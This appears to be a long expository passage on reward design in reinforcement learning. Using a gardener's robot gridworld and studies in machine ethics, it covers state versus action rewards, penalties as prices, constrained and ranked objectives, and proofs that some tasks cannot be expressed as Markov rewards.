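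Abel and colleagues prove a result about the opposite situation, where the designer wants particular actions whatever their effects. For example, an environment might have two rooms and two buttons. In one version, button 1 keeps the agent in its room and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the other version, the effects are swapped. The task in both versions is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2.

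In the first version, this behaviour takes the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 produces it. In the second version, the same behaviour takes the agent to room 2 and keeps it there, so the designer has to swap the rewards. No single reward on rooms works in both versions, but a state-action reward of 1 for each correct press does, because the agent earns 1 on every step only by pressing the buttons as instructed. Abel and colleagues suspect that other tasks cause the same trouble for state-action and transition rewards, but their proof covers only rewards on states.

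### The choice of states is part of the specification

Skalse and colleagues call the choice between the three forms "usually a formality" when a designer is modelling a task, since extra states can make up for a simpler reward function. The conversions above support this, provided the designer can change the states. Abel and colleagues take the states and actions as given, and the form of the reward then matters. Skalse and colleagues also caution that people who infer rewards from data may have no information about the extra states.

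A reward of −1.7 for the flowerbed is an incomplete instruction, because what it penalises depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the robot's cell, the penalty applies to accidents and deliberate steps alike. If the state also includes the previous cell and the last action, the gardener can exempt accidents. If it includes the condition of the flowers, she can exempt careful steps. By choosing what the state includes, she partly decides what to penalise before she writes down any reward.

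*Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows the state to contain almost anything that might help the agent decide, such as memories or whether something has just surprised the agent. It describes choosing what to include as still "more art than science".

Leaving information out of the state can change the robot's behaviour even if every reward stays the same. Suppose the wind has dropped and the flowers are in bloom on half of all days. Stepping on them carries a penalty of 3 when they are in bloom and no penalty otherwise. If the robot's state is only its cell, it can respond only to the average penalty of 1.5. The short route is then worth 7.5, more than the gravel's 7.29, so the robot crosses the flowers every day. If the state also records whether the flowers are in bloom, the short route is worth 6 when they are and 9 when they are not. The robot then takes the gravel whenever they are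 in bloom, and its average return rises from 7.5 to 8.145.

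## Writing outcomes and duties as rewards

When the gardener penalises the robot for entering the flowers, she might mean that each visit does a certain amount of damage, or that the robot must keep off. The first meaning is usually expressed in *evaluative* words, such as good, bad and worse, and the second in *deontic* words, such as required, permitted and forbidden. In a reward function, she can express either meaning only with numbers.

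### Good, right, fitting and a reason

Knoks and Slavkovik work out which of these words apply to which parts of a reinforcement learning system. They note that evaluative words come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, while an action is simply right or wrong. They also add words about fittingness and words about reasons. A response is *fitting* if it gets things right. Giving money to a medical charity because people are dying is fitting, but giving it because most doctors have brown eyes is not. A *reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act, such as a promise or a person in danger.

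For the sake of illustration, Knoks and Slavkovik treat reward as the agent's self-interest. (Whether an agent ought to maximise its reward at all is a separate question.) Suppose the gardener sets a penalty of 1 for stepping onto the flowers, so that the short route returns 8 and the gravel route 7.29. Their analysis then comes out like this:

| Part of the system | Words that apply | In the garden |
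|---|---|---|
| A reward | good or bad to some degree, perhaps a reason | −1 is bad, and perhaps a reason against the step |
| An action, judged by its own reward | good, bad or neutral | stepping onto the flowers is bad, going up to the gravel is neutral |
| An action, judged by the best policy | right or wrong, fitting or unfitting | stepping onto the flowers is right, going up is wrong |
| A policy | better or worse, right or wrong, fitting or unfitting | crossing the flowers is best and right |

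The step onto the flowers is bad in that its own reward is negative, but it is still the right step because the policy with the highest return includes it.

Maximising makes the best available action right and any worse action wrong, however small the difference in value. If the penalty rises from 1.70 to 1.72, the value of the step falls by only 0.02, but the step changes from right to wrong. At exactly 1.71 the two routes have equal value, so the robot may take either.

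Rewards come in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik don't think it makes sense to call a reward right or fitting. They consider calling it a reason and see two problems. People usually have several reasons for and against the same act, but a reward function gives each action only one number. Reasons also differ in kind, and it isn't obvious that anyone can add up, for example, a promise and an injury.

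Calling the reward an amount of goodness leads to a similar problem. Going for a run is good for a person's health and bad for their comfort, but a single reward can represent the run as good or bad in only one respect. In the garden, the robot could receive the same penalty of 1 for crushing 1 unit of petals as for crushing 3 units of petals and 2 units of weeds, because the crushed weeds offset some of the penalty.

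Knoks and Slavkovik care about this because they want an agent's verdicts to have explanations. A person who is asked why it is right to save a drowning child and miss a promised dinner with a friend can point to the danger and admit that the promise still counted for something. If an agent is trained on one number, the only explanation for its choice is that it maximised the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that morality needs at least a reward function separate from the one for the agent's task.

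A designer could partly answer the objection by recording a separate number for each consideration and adding them only at the end. She could then use her notes to explain the total. But the agent would still learn only from the total, and adding the numbers would still treat a broken promise as being as bad as some number of bruises.

### State rewards for outcomes, action rewards for duties

Work on *machine ethics*, the study of how machines can behave ethically, often pairs reward with *consequentialism*, which judges acts by their outcomes, and rules with *deontology*, which judges acts by whether they conform to duties. Dargasz (2025) describes both pairings in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* and objects that each commits the designer to a contested family of theories. One could draw a similar pairing within reward functions,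 matching rewards on states with outcomes and rewards on actions with duties.

The two penalties in the windy garden give this some support, since only the one for being on the flowers counted accidents.

At first sight, the agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) fit the pairing too. Two agents play a game over and over, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version called the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. The state consists of the two moves from the last round. The selfish agent learns from its own payoff, while the moral agents learn only from a moral reward:

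| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the sum of both players' payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

After each round, the new state records the two moves the players have just made, and those moves determine the payoffs. The utilitarian reward therefore depends only on the new state. The deontological reward depends on what the other player did one round earlier, which the new state no longer contains, so it has to be defined on a state-action pair.

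It fails for kindness. Tennant and colleagues class kindness as a norm rather than a concern for consequences, but its reward depends only on the agent's own latest move. The new state records that move, so the reward can also be written as a reward on states. If the state also held the moves from one round earlier, the deontological reward could be written that way too, with the same returns.

The pairing fails in the other direction too. In the windy garden, the penalty of 0.34 for moving right from Gravel 1 is a reward on an action, but it stands for the damage a gust would do on average. Duties can also come from rewards on states, as in the logic used in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), where an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally. If the garden's duties came only from a reward of 10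 for entering Goal, the robot would have a duty to cross the flowers, because its best policy always crosses them.

Researchers also don't classify their own field by the form of the reward. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) count a design as deontological if it writes down norms and then optimises. They usually count other designs as consequentialist, unless they draw on virtues or human values. Four of the papers they review come from one team and use the same game, yet they class two as consequentialist and two as deontological.

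Whether rewards attach to states or to state-action pairs, the agent maximises their sum, and duties don't usually work like that. Suppose the gardener gives the robot a reward of −5 for each deliberate step onto the flowers. If one such step now would prevent two later, the robot should take it. But many people think a person must not break one promise just to avoid breaking two others. Discounting also makes later violations count for less, although a duty doesn't weaken because somebody breaks it later. The same step reduces the robot's total by 5 if it takes it on its first move, but by 4.05 if it goes round by Gravel 2 and takes it on its third.

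Dargasz argues that reward can implement an ethical theory only if the theory can be restated in terms of consequences. Philosophers dispute whether all ethical theories can be. Her argument concerns rewards for outcomes. A designer can also reward acts themselves, which avoids part of her objection, but not the part about adding rewards together.

Tennant and colleagues tested how the different rewards affected behaviour by running each pairing of agents 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents all ended up cooperating with everyone, and the selfish agent exploited them in every run. Rewarding outcomes and penalising breaches of duty therefore led to the same behaviour in this game. The deontological agents also produced total payoffs as high as the utilitarian agents did, both in this game and in two others.

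The deontological agent cooperates with the selfish one even though its reward doesn't favour cooperation. When the other player has just defected, the agent can defend itself by defecting without breaking its duty, but both moves earn 0. It can also avoid every later penalty by cooperating when its duty requires it, so both moves have a Q-value of exactly 0. Presumably the agent kept cooperating only because of how the program breaks ties.

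The equality agent did learn to defect against the selfish one. Payoffs are equal when both players defect, so it earned the full 1 that way, whereas cooperating with a defector would have earned it 0.4. With a second equality agent it ended in mutual defection in half the runs. The designers wanted equality, and two players who each get 2 are as equal as two who each get 3. (Longer training did bring it slowly to cooperation.)

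### A finite penalty is a price

In the garden without wind, a penalty above 1.71 keeps the robot off the flowers as long as Goal is worth 10. Suppose the delivery becomes more urgent and the gardener raises Goal to 100. Before the penalty, the short route is now worth 90 and the gravel route 72.9, so the penalty has to exceed 17.1. A penalty of 5, which was enough before, leaves the short route at 85, still more than the gravel route, so the robot crosses the flowers.

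| Reward for Goal | Penalty needed to protect the flowers | Best route with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 1.71 | gravel |
| 20 | above 3.42 | gravel |
| 30 | above 5.13 | flowers |
| 100 | above 17.1 | flowers |

The threshold is always 0.171 times the reward for Goal. Whatever finite penalty the gardener chooses, crossing the flowers becomes the best policy if the Goal reward is more than about 5.85 times as large. Her penalty only sets how much the robot will give up to stay off the flowers. If she meant "keep off, however urgent the delivery", a penalty of 5 doesn't express that.

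In a garden without wind, she could choose an enormous penalty, provided she knows the largest reward the robot could gain by crossing. With wind, a penalty for being on the flowers can also be too large. The robot would still prefer the gravel route to the other one, but it can also stay in Start forever, for a return of 0. With a gust probability of 0.2, the gravel route has an expected return of 7.452 minus 0.18 times the penalty, so the robot does best to stay in Start if the penalty is above 41.4.

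The deontological agent has no other reward to weigh against its −5, so any other negative number would have given the same best policy. If a designer added the −5 to the game's payoffs, a large enough gain could outweigh it. Against a player who always cooperates, the agent would then earn 3 per round by cooperating and 4 − 5 = −1 by defecting. If the stakes were ten times as high, it would earn 30 by cooperating and 40 − 5 = 35 by defecting.

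Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, found the same trade-off when they tuned rewards by hand. They trained simulated drones on 20×20 grids to drop aid after a disaster, to cross a game reserve without scaring the animals, and to carry a defibrillator to a patient. For the reserve, they tried penalties of 10 and 50 for scaring animals, and rewards of 10, 50 and 100 for arriving. The penalty of 50 with the reward of 10 gave the best results, as one would expect from the garden example. Even so, the drones with hand-written rewards often disturbed the wildlife.

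Their alternative, *modelled ethics*, takes the numbers from models that specialists already use. For the reserve, it is a model of predator and prey populations. For the defibrillator, it is an estimate of survival after t minutes, 0.549 × t^−0.584, which gives about 55% after one minute and 21% after five. They shifted these rewards below zero so that the drone wouldn't circle over valuable cells, the same danger as with the gardener's bonus per move. (All the rewards depend only on the next state, although one principle behind the medical case, "do no harm", looks like a duty.)

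Rigley and colleagues then compared one modelled reward with five hand-written ones on five grids per setting, for 90 experiments in all. In the reserve, the modelled reward led to no disturbance on any grid. With the defibrillator, it only matched the best hand-written reward, and a plain penalty of 1 per step did just as well. In the disaster setting, it relieved more total damage than the average hand-written reward on four of the five grids, but the best hand-written one did better on some grids.

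These results mainly show how much hand-written rewards vary. One person wrote them all, and the measures of success came largely from the same models used to produce the modelled rewards, which gives the modelled rewards an advantage. Someone still has to choose the reward for arriving, which was 50 in all three settings, so the model doesn't determine how much the wildlife is worth compared with the drone's task.

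### Measuring the price from behaviour

Researchers can also start from an agent's behaviour and ask how much it values doing the right thing. The philosopher Julia Haas proposed *moral gridworlds*, small grids in which an agent learns to respond to moral considerations. *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a short statement of the proposal, describes one in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. It draws on games from behavioural economics, such as the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Haas hopes that such grids will help explain human moral thinking and guide the design of artificial agents. So far the proposal has a worked-out example but no experimental results.

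Fair offers alone wouldn't reveal much about such an agent. If other players reject unfair splits, an agent that cares only about money also learns to offer fair ones.

Haas also co-wrote *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment designed to tell such motives apart. It starts with the example of a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer goes home once the date leaves, the motive becomes clear. More generally, as helping requires more sacrifice, someone who helps for moral reasons should keep going for longer than someone with other motives.

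Their grid contains a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick and eat any fruit. The short one can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees, so it sometimes needs the tall agent to pick a fruit and drop it. The tall agent's reward is the fruit it eats, minus β times the amount by which its recent rewards exceed the short agent's. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then made helping harder by widening the desert between the yellow fruit and the red to sizes of up to 20, though the agents had trained only with sizes up to 15.

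All three agents helped less as the desert grew. The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5, and the one with β = 0.25 stopped helping once doing so reduced its own reward. Each agent trades its own reward against the other agent's, so a larger weight on the other's rewards leads to more help, but beyond some distance the loss is too large to justify helping.

Mao and colleagues say they can't yet conclude anything about moral cognition from this. An agent might keep helping only because it is slow to adapt whenever an action becomes less rewarding. To rule that out, they would have to make a morally neutral action less rewarding as well and see whether the agent gives it up sooner than helping. They suspect their agents would fail such a test. If the short agent disappeared, the tall one probably wouldn't detect the change.

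### Limits in place of prices

A designer can express a prohibition as a constraint instead of including it in the reward. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return among policies whose expected cost stays within a limit. If the gardener counts each visit to the flowers as a cost of 1 and sets the limit at 0, the robot takes the gravel whether Goal is worth 10 or 100.

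Because the limit applies to the average, a limit above 0 lets the robot trample the flowers on some trips and still satisfy it. With a limit of 0.1 and no wind, the robot does best to cross the flowers on one trip in ten, chosen at random, and its expected return is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.461.

Many algorithms still enforce such limits through a penalty, which they raise during training while the agent exceeds the limit and lower while it is below the limit. With a limit of 0.1, the right penalty in the garden is 1.71 if Goal is worth 10, and 17.1 if it is worth 100. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, the gardener chooses how often the robot may visit the flowers, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it.

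Makarova and Abbas write their constraints in a logic for statements about probability and time, for example, that the agent reaches its goal while avoiding a pit with probability at least 0.5. They have in mind cases like a home-care robot whose reward favours finishing its tasks quickly, but whose users also expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast unless it is a fasting day. A designer would find it hard to balance all this with numbers. Their algorithm improves a policy step by step while still satisfying the constraint. It stops at a policy that no small change can improve, which may not be the best one overall.

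Another way to keep morality and the task apart is to train a separate policy for each. Noothigattu and colleagues did this in 2019 with the video game Pac-Man, in an experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik describe. The ethical rule was not to eat ghosts. One policy learned from the game's own rewards, which were 10 for a dot, 500 for clearing all the dots, 200 for eating a scared ghost and −500 for running into any other ghost. The other learned from demonstrations of play that followed the rule. The researchers inferred a reward function from these demonstrations, and its weight of about −0.97 for eating ghosts showed that it reflected the rule. A third component chose at each moment which policy to follow. By changing one setting, the researchers could make Pac-Man eat no ghosts or score more points.

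That setting is another way to weigh ghosts against points. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the "ethical" policy isn't purely ethical. The people who gave the demonstrations were also trying to play well, so the inferred rewards mix points with moral penalties, and nobody can tell how much of a reward comes from each.

### Ranked objectives

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each value its own reward function and rank the values in a fixed order. The agent first maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value. Among the policies that do so, it maximises the reward for the next value, and so on. One value, achievement, stands for the agent's own task and never ranks first. In the game they use most, rubbish blocks the agent's way, and the agent should carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at others.

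Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to the Pac-Man one because it lets an act be good in several respects. They have doubts about the fixed order, because saving a child matters more than keeping a promise to come to dinner, but in other situations a promise might outweigh somebody's welfare. They also think achievement isn't a moral value. If it ranks anywhere but last, the agent will sometimes put its task before morality.

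In the garden, a robot that ranks the flowers above Goal keeps to the gravel, however large the reward for reaching Goal. This ranking may be too strict when there is wind. If landing on the flowers counts against the robot even when a gust blows it there, the robot never leaves Start, even if the chance of a gust is one in a million, because no gain in a lower-ranked value can make up for any loss in a higher one.

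Single reward functions can't express every task with several objectives, as later proofs show, but large weights can come close to a ranking. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, use them to score agents on 98 grid versions of the trolley problem. They score each norm from 0 to 1. The lowest norm gets a weight of 1, and each higher one gets a weight of

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

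where β is the smallest difference in score that should matter. With β = 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1. A third norm above them would get 20,200.

In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with three people, or push one bystander in front of it. The first norm forbids harming someone by pushing, and the second forbids deaths, measured as a share of five. Here are the scores under both rankings:

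| Choice | Deaths | No pushing ranked first | Fewest deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order of the norms changes the best choice from switching to pushing. Even the top norm has a finite weight, though a very large one, so a large enough difference in deaths can outweigh a difference of less than half a percentage point in the chance of pushing someone.

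Rosen and colleagues trained agents on a task reward of 100 for reaching a goal, −1 per step and −100 for coming to harm, with a separate cost for breaking norms. All the trained agents used versions of standard learning algorithms. One ignored the norms. A second had the cost subtracted from its reward, which makes it an ordinary penalty. Two others had a limit on the cost, either through an adjustable penalty or through CPO, a method that keeps each change to the policy small. These are three of the fourteen comparisons:

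| Scenario | Fixed penalty | CPO | Adjustable penalty | Task reward only | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, no pushing ranked first | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| Standard switch, fewest deaths ranked first | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Push, switch or sacrifice itself | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

The fixed penalty came first in all fourteen. The adjustable penalty did worse than random moves in thirteen, and CPO did so in two. These results are stronger evidence that it is hard to train agents under a limit than that a penalty expresses a duty better than a limit does. A fixed penalty works well as long as the designer knows what it has to outweigh, and here she could see the task reward when she set it.

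The first time an agent breaks a rule about actions in an episode, it receives a penalty equal to the rule's full weight. Breaking the rule again in that episode adds no penalty, so once an agent has pushed one person, the rule gives it no reason not to push another. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict order of norms cannot represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally strong.

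### Removing the action and reasoning about duties

The gardener could also take the forbidden moves away. If the robot can't choose to move right in Start or down in Gravel 2, only a gust can put it on the flowers, however large the reward for Goal is. A *shield* works this way, blocking unsafe actions before the agent can take them. Dargasz describes a related design by Neufeld and colleagues, a *normative supervisor* that uses rules written in deontic logic to filter out actions. The designers can rank the rules, so they decide openly what happens when two conflict instead of leaving it to the sizes of the rewards.

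*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023), a manifesto by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show why the rules are hard to write. Nobody has defined "harm" for every situation a robot might meet. Rules can also contradict each other. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stops because moving in any direction would bring it closer to breaking one of the laws, and its inaction endangers the people it works with. Ranking the rules would help, but people disagree about the ranking. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi recommend combining explicit principles with learning.

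Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, add that rules tend to fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't give the agent lasting habits. They would rather train virtues, understood as habits that survive a change of incentives. One method they discuss starts from a template of virtuous behaviour and subtracts λ times the agent's deviation from it, so that the agent maximises

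expected return − λ × deviation.

With a finite λ, this is again a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh, now for acting out of character. Ghasemi and Crowley seem aware of the difficulty. They ask whether any such method can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number, and suggest that the problem may come from standard reinforcement learning itself.

Dargasz illustrates another limitation of blocking actions with a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People stand on the bridge, and sometimes someone falls into the river and will drown unless the robot helps. A shield can stop the robot from pushing people off the bridge, but it can't make the robot rescue anyone, because a rescue takes a series of moves that the robot first has to learn.

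Her own design starts from reasons, expressed as rules that lead from facts to obligations: if someone is in the water, rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off. When the robot can't obey both rules, it follows the one with higher priority. One part of the system enforces the ban on pushing, for example with a shield, and another carries out the rescue with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a *moral judge* tells it which reason it overlooked, and the robot adds a rule. The judge could be a group of people with a stake in the system, but in the prototype Dargasz built, it was a program. In first tests, the prototype learned such reasons and acted on them.

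This comes closer to what Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, because the robot has several reasons of different kinds and its designers can explain a verdict by pointing to them. Reward still trains the rescue, but it no longer determines whether a rescue matters more than a clear bridge or an on-time delivery. However, the ranking of reasons ignores consequences and their probabilities, which a reward function weighs. If rescuing ranks above not pushing, it does so whether a push would probably be harmless or almost certainly fatal. Dargasz lists this neglect among the design's open problems.

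## Tasks that no such reward function can express

Suppose the garden robot makes one delivery each morning and one each evening. The flowers can recover from one crossing a day but not from two, and the gardener wants one delivery to be fast. So she wants the robot to cross the flowers on exactly one of the trips, and she doesn't mind which. If the state records only the time of day and the robot's cell, no Markov reward can express this preference.

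### What counts as a task

To show that reward can't express some task, one needs a definition of a task that doesn't mention reward. Abel and colleagues use three.

| Kind of task | What the designer specifies | Example in the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | which policies are good enough | either route to Goal will do |
| Ordering of policies | which policies are better than which, perhaps leaving some unranked | gravel route above flower route, flower route above staying in Start |
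| Ordering of trajectories | which courses of events of a fixed length are better than which | reaching Goal in four moves on gravel above reaching it in two over the flowers |

All the policies here are deterministic, meaning that each chooses one action in each state. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. For the two orderings, the values or returns must follow the designer's ranking.

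Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has only two states and two actions.

### Why the robot can't learn to cross exactly once

We can treat each trip as a single choice between the flowers (F) and the gravel (G). The two states are morning and evening, which alternate forever. The four policies are FF, FG, GF and GG, where the first letter is the morning route.

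Write m(F) and m(G) for the morning rewards, e(F) and e(G) for the evening ones, and γ for the discount from one trip to the next. Starting in the morning, a policy that chooses x and then y has the value

V(xy) = [m(x) + γe(y)] / (1 − γ²).

It follows that

V(FG) + V(GF) = V(FF) + V(GG),

because each side contains each of the four rewards exactly once. Now suppose FG and GF are both best, with value V\*. The right-hand side must then equal 2V\*. Neither FF nor GG can be worth more than V\*, so both are worth exactly V\*. A robot that tramples the flowers twice a day does as well as one that crosses once, and so does a robot that never crosses.

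No such reward function can express the looser version either. If FG and GF were each worth more than both FF and GG, the values of FG and GF would add up to more than those of FF and GG, but the two sums are equal.

A more general argument shows why different dynamics or a different discount factor wouldn't help. With a Markov reward, the best action in the evening doesn't depend on what the robot did in the morning. If FG and GF are both optimal and reach both states, then both routes are best choices in the morning and both are best choices in the evening. Any combination of best choices is optimal, so all four policies are. (If a policy never reaches the second state, its choice there makes no difference to its value, and again an unwanted policy ties with a wanted one.)

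When every policy visits every state, a set of policies can therefore be exactly the optimal ones only if it contains every policy that picks from a list of permitted actions in each state. A state-action reward of 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the others expresses any such set. With four states and three actions, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 of these sets, out of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of policies. Most of the sets that no such reward can express are arbitrary lists that nobody would want as a task, but they include "exactly once a day".

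No such reward function can express "always move in the same direction", another of Abel and colleagues' examples. The robot can start in any cell of a grid and may choose up, down, left or right, but it has to stick with its choice. If a reward function makes all four acceptable policies optimal, then every direction is an optimal move in every cell, so a robot that zigzags earns just as much reward.

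The looser version makes some more tasks expressible. If the gardener only wants to rule out crossing the flowers twice a day, the acceptable policies are FG, GF and GG. No reward function can make these three equally good without making FF just as good, but a reward of 1 for gravel and 0 for flowers ranks all three above FF. It also ranks GG above the other two, which she may not have intended.

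Abel and colleagues give a second kind of counterexample, which seems less troubling. A robot that always crosses the flowers never enters Gravel 3, so its value from Start can't depend on what it would do there. If the gardener accepts one policy that always crosses the flowers and rejects another that differs only in Gravel 3, no reward function can express that preference. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues don't count such preferences as goals, because the two policies lead to exactly the same events.

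### Finding a reward function, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a reward function for a task whenever one exists. It uses *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities.

The method applies because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. For each state s and action a, let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later times discounted. Then

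V = Σ ρ(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

The dynamics and the policy fix every ρ, so only the rewards are unknown. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has four steps:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute ρ for every policy in the set and on the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least ε.
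4. Search for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return them, and otherwise report that no reward function works.

(The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, because otherwise the program could increase ε forever by scaling them up.)

In the example of the two trips, the fringe consists of FF and GG. Step 3 requires V(FF) + ε and V(GG) + ε to be at most the common value of FG and GF. Adding the two inequalities and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that there is no such reward function.

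It can ignore unacceptable policies beyond the fringe because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state. Starting from an unacceptable policy, a chain of such improvements ends at an optimal one. The requirements ensure that this optimal policy is acceptable, so the chain has to pass through the fringe. Every acceptable policy is better than the fringe policy on the chain, which is at least as good as the policy where the chain began.

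This saves a lot of work. Russell and Norvig's grid has nine cells where the robot can act, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 27 neighbours. For orderings, the running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons the designer writes down, though a complete ranking of the policies would still be very long.

If the task covers several environments, the algorithm can combine their constraints and look for one reward function that works in all of them. It must be free to use any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard for policy orderings if the rewards must come from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case.

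### Two experiments with the algorithm

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They generated small environments, usually with four states, three actions, random dynamics and γ = 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually two per set, and checked whether a reward function could express each set. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the dynamics, the size of the set, and how much the policies in it differed.

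In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew and especially as their policies became more different from one another. This fits the argument about combinations, since two policies that differ in many states generate many mixtures, all of which would also have to be acceptable. The experiment shows that the counterexamples aren't isolated, but we can't infer much from random sets of policies about how often a designer's actual wishes are inexpressible.

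The second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function that the algorithm designed. It used the Russell and Norvig grid with a total slip probability of 0.35. The task consisted of two acceptable policies, neither of which takes risks near the −1 exit. Abel and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with either the designed reward or the ordinary rewards of 1 and −1 at the exits. They ran each version 50 times, with 250 ten-step episodes per run, and measured how closely the learned policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones.

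With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the ordinary reward, it learned more slowly and ended slightly short of a perfect match. Abel and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the ordinary reward worse, because the ordinary reward favours different policies. The comparison also gives an advantage to the designed reward, which was computed from the same policies that the experiment used as the standard.

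That advantage points to a larger problem with defining tasks as sets of policies. A designer who can list the acceptable policies could simply give one to the agent. Bowling and colleagues object that the agent then needs little intelligence beyond what it takes to carry out a policy somebody else has already found. They start instead from preferences over what happens, and leave the agent to work out how to bring about the preferred outcomes.

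### The conditions for a Markov reward

Their theorem concerns a designer who compares *histories*, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and gambles over histories. Four of its conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
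- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A designer whose preferences meet these four conditions can score each history with a utility u and compare gambles by their average utility. She could already reward the agent for each step by the amount it adds to u, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before. For the reward to be Markov, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it requires that

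u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A means that one step t happens first and then A. The step may shrink the difference between A and B, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse it.

The five conditions hold if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, such that higher expected utility always means a better gamble. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor may depend on the step.

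The gardener's wish for exactly one crossing breaks the fifth condition. After a morning on the flowers, she prefers gravel in the evening, so the condition requires gravel to be better than flowers when considered alone. After a morning on gravel, she prefers flowers, so the condition also requires the opposite.

A limit on the average number of crossings breaks independence instead. Suppose the gardener wants the highest return she can get with the robot crossing on at most 10% of trips. She prefers always taking the gravel, which returns 7.29, to crossing on 20% of trips, which exceeds the limit. Mixing each option half and half with always taking the gravel leaves the first unchanged, but in the second the robot crosses on only 10% of trips, which is within the limit, and the return is 7.461. Her preference reverses to the second option, so no Markov reward can represent her preferences.

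Strictly ranked objectives violate continuity. If the gardener puts keeping off the flowers before everything else, she prefers a safe delivery to no delivery, and no delivery to a crossing. She also prefers no delivery to a gamble between a safe delivery and a crossing, however small the chance of a crossing, unless that chance is zero, in which case she prefers the gamble. Continuity requires some chance of a crossing at which she is indifferent between the gamble and no delivery, and there is none.

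*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that when continuity fails, the single reward is replaced by a list of numbers at each step, which the agent treats as ranked objectives. It also shows that the best policies in such problems keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, whereas the best policies under limits on averages do not.

A task is inexpressible if the designer's preferences violate one of the conditions, but those preferences may still be reasonable. Many people would hesitate to call a limit on average pollution irrational, and the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some values, such as justice and mercy, can't be ranked against each other, which would violate completeness.

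### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at particular families of tasks, where a task is an ordering of all policies, including random ones. They want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because learning in complex environments usually stops short of the best policy. If a designer only wants one deterministic policy to be best, some reward function can always achieve that, for example one that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes.

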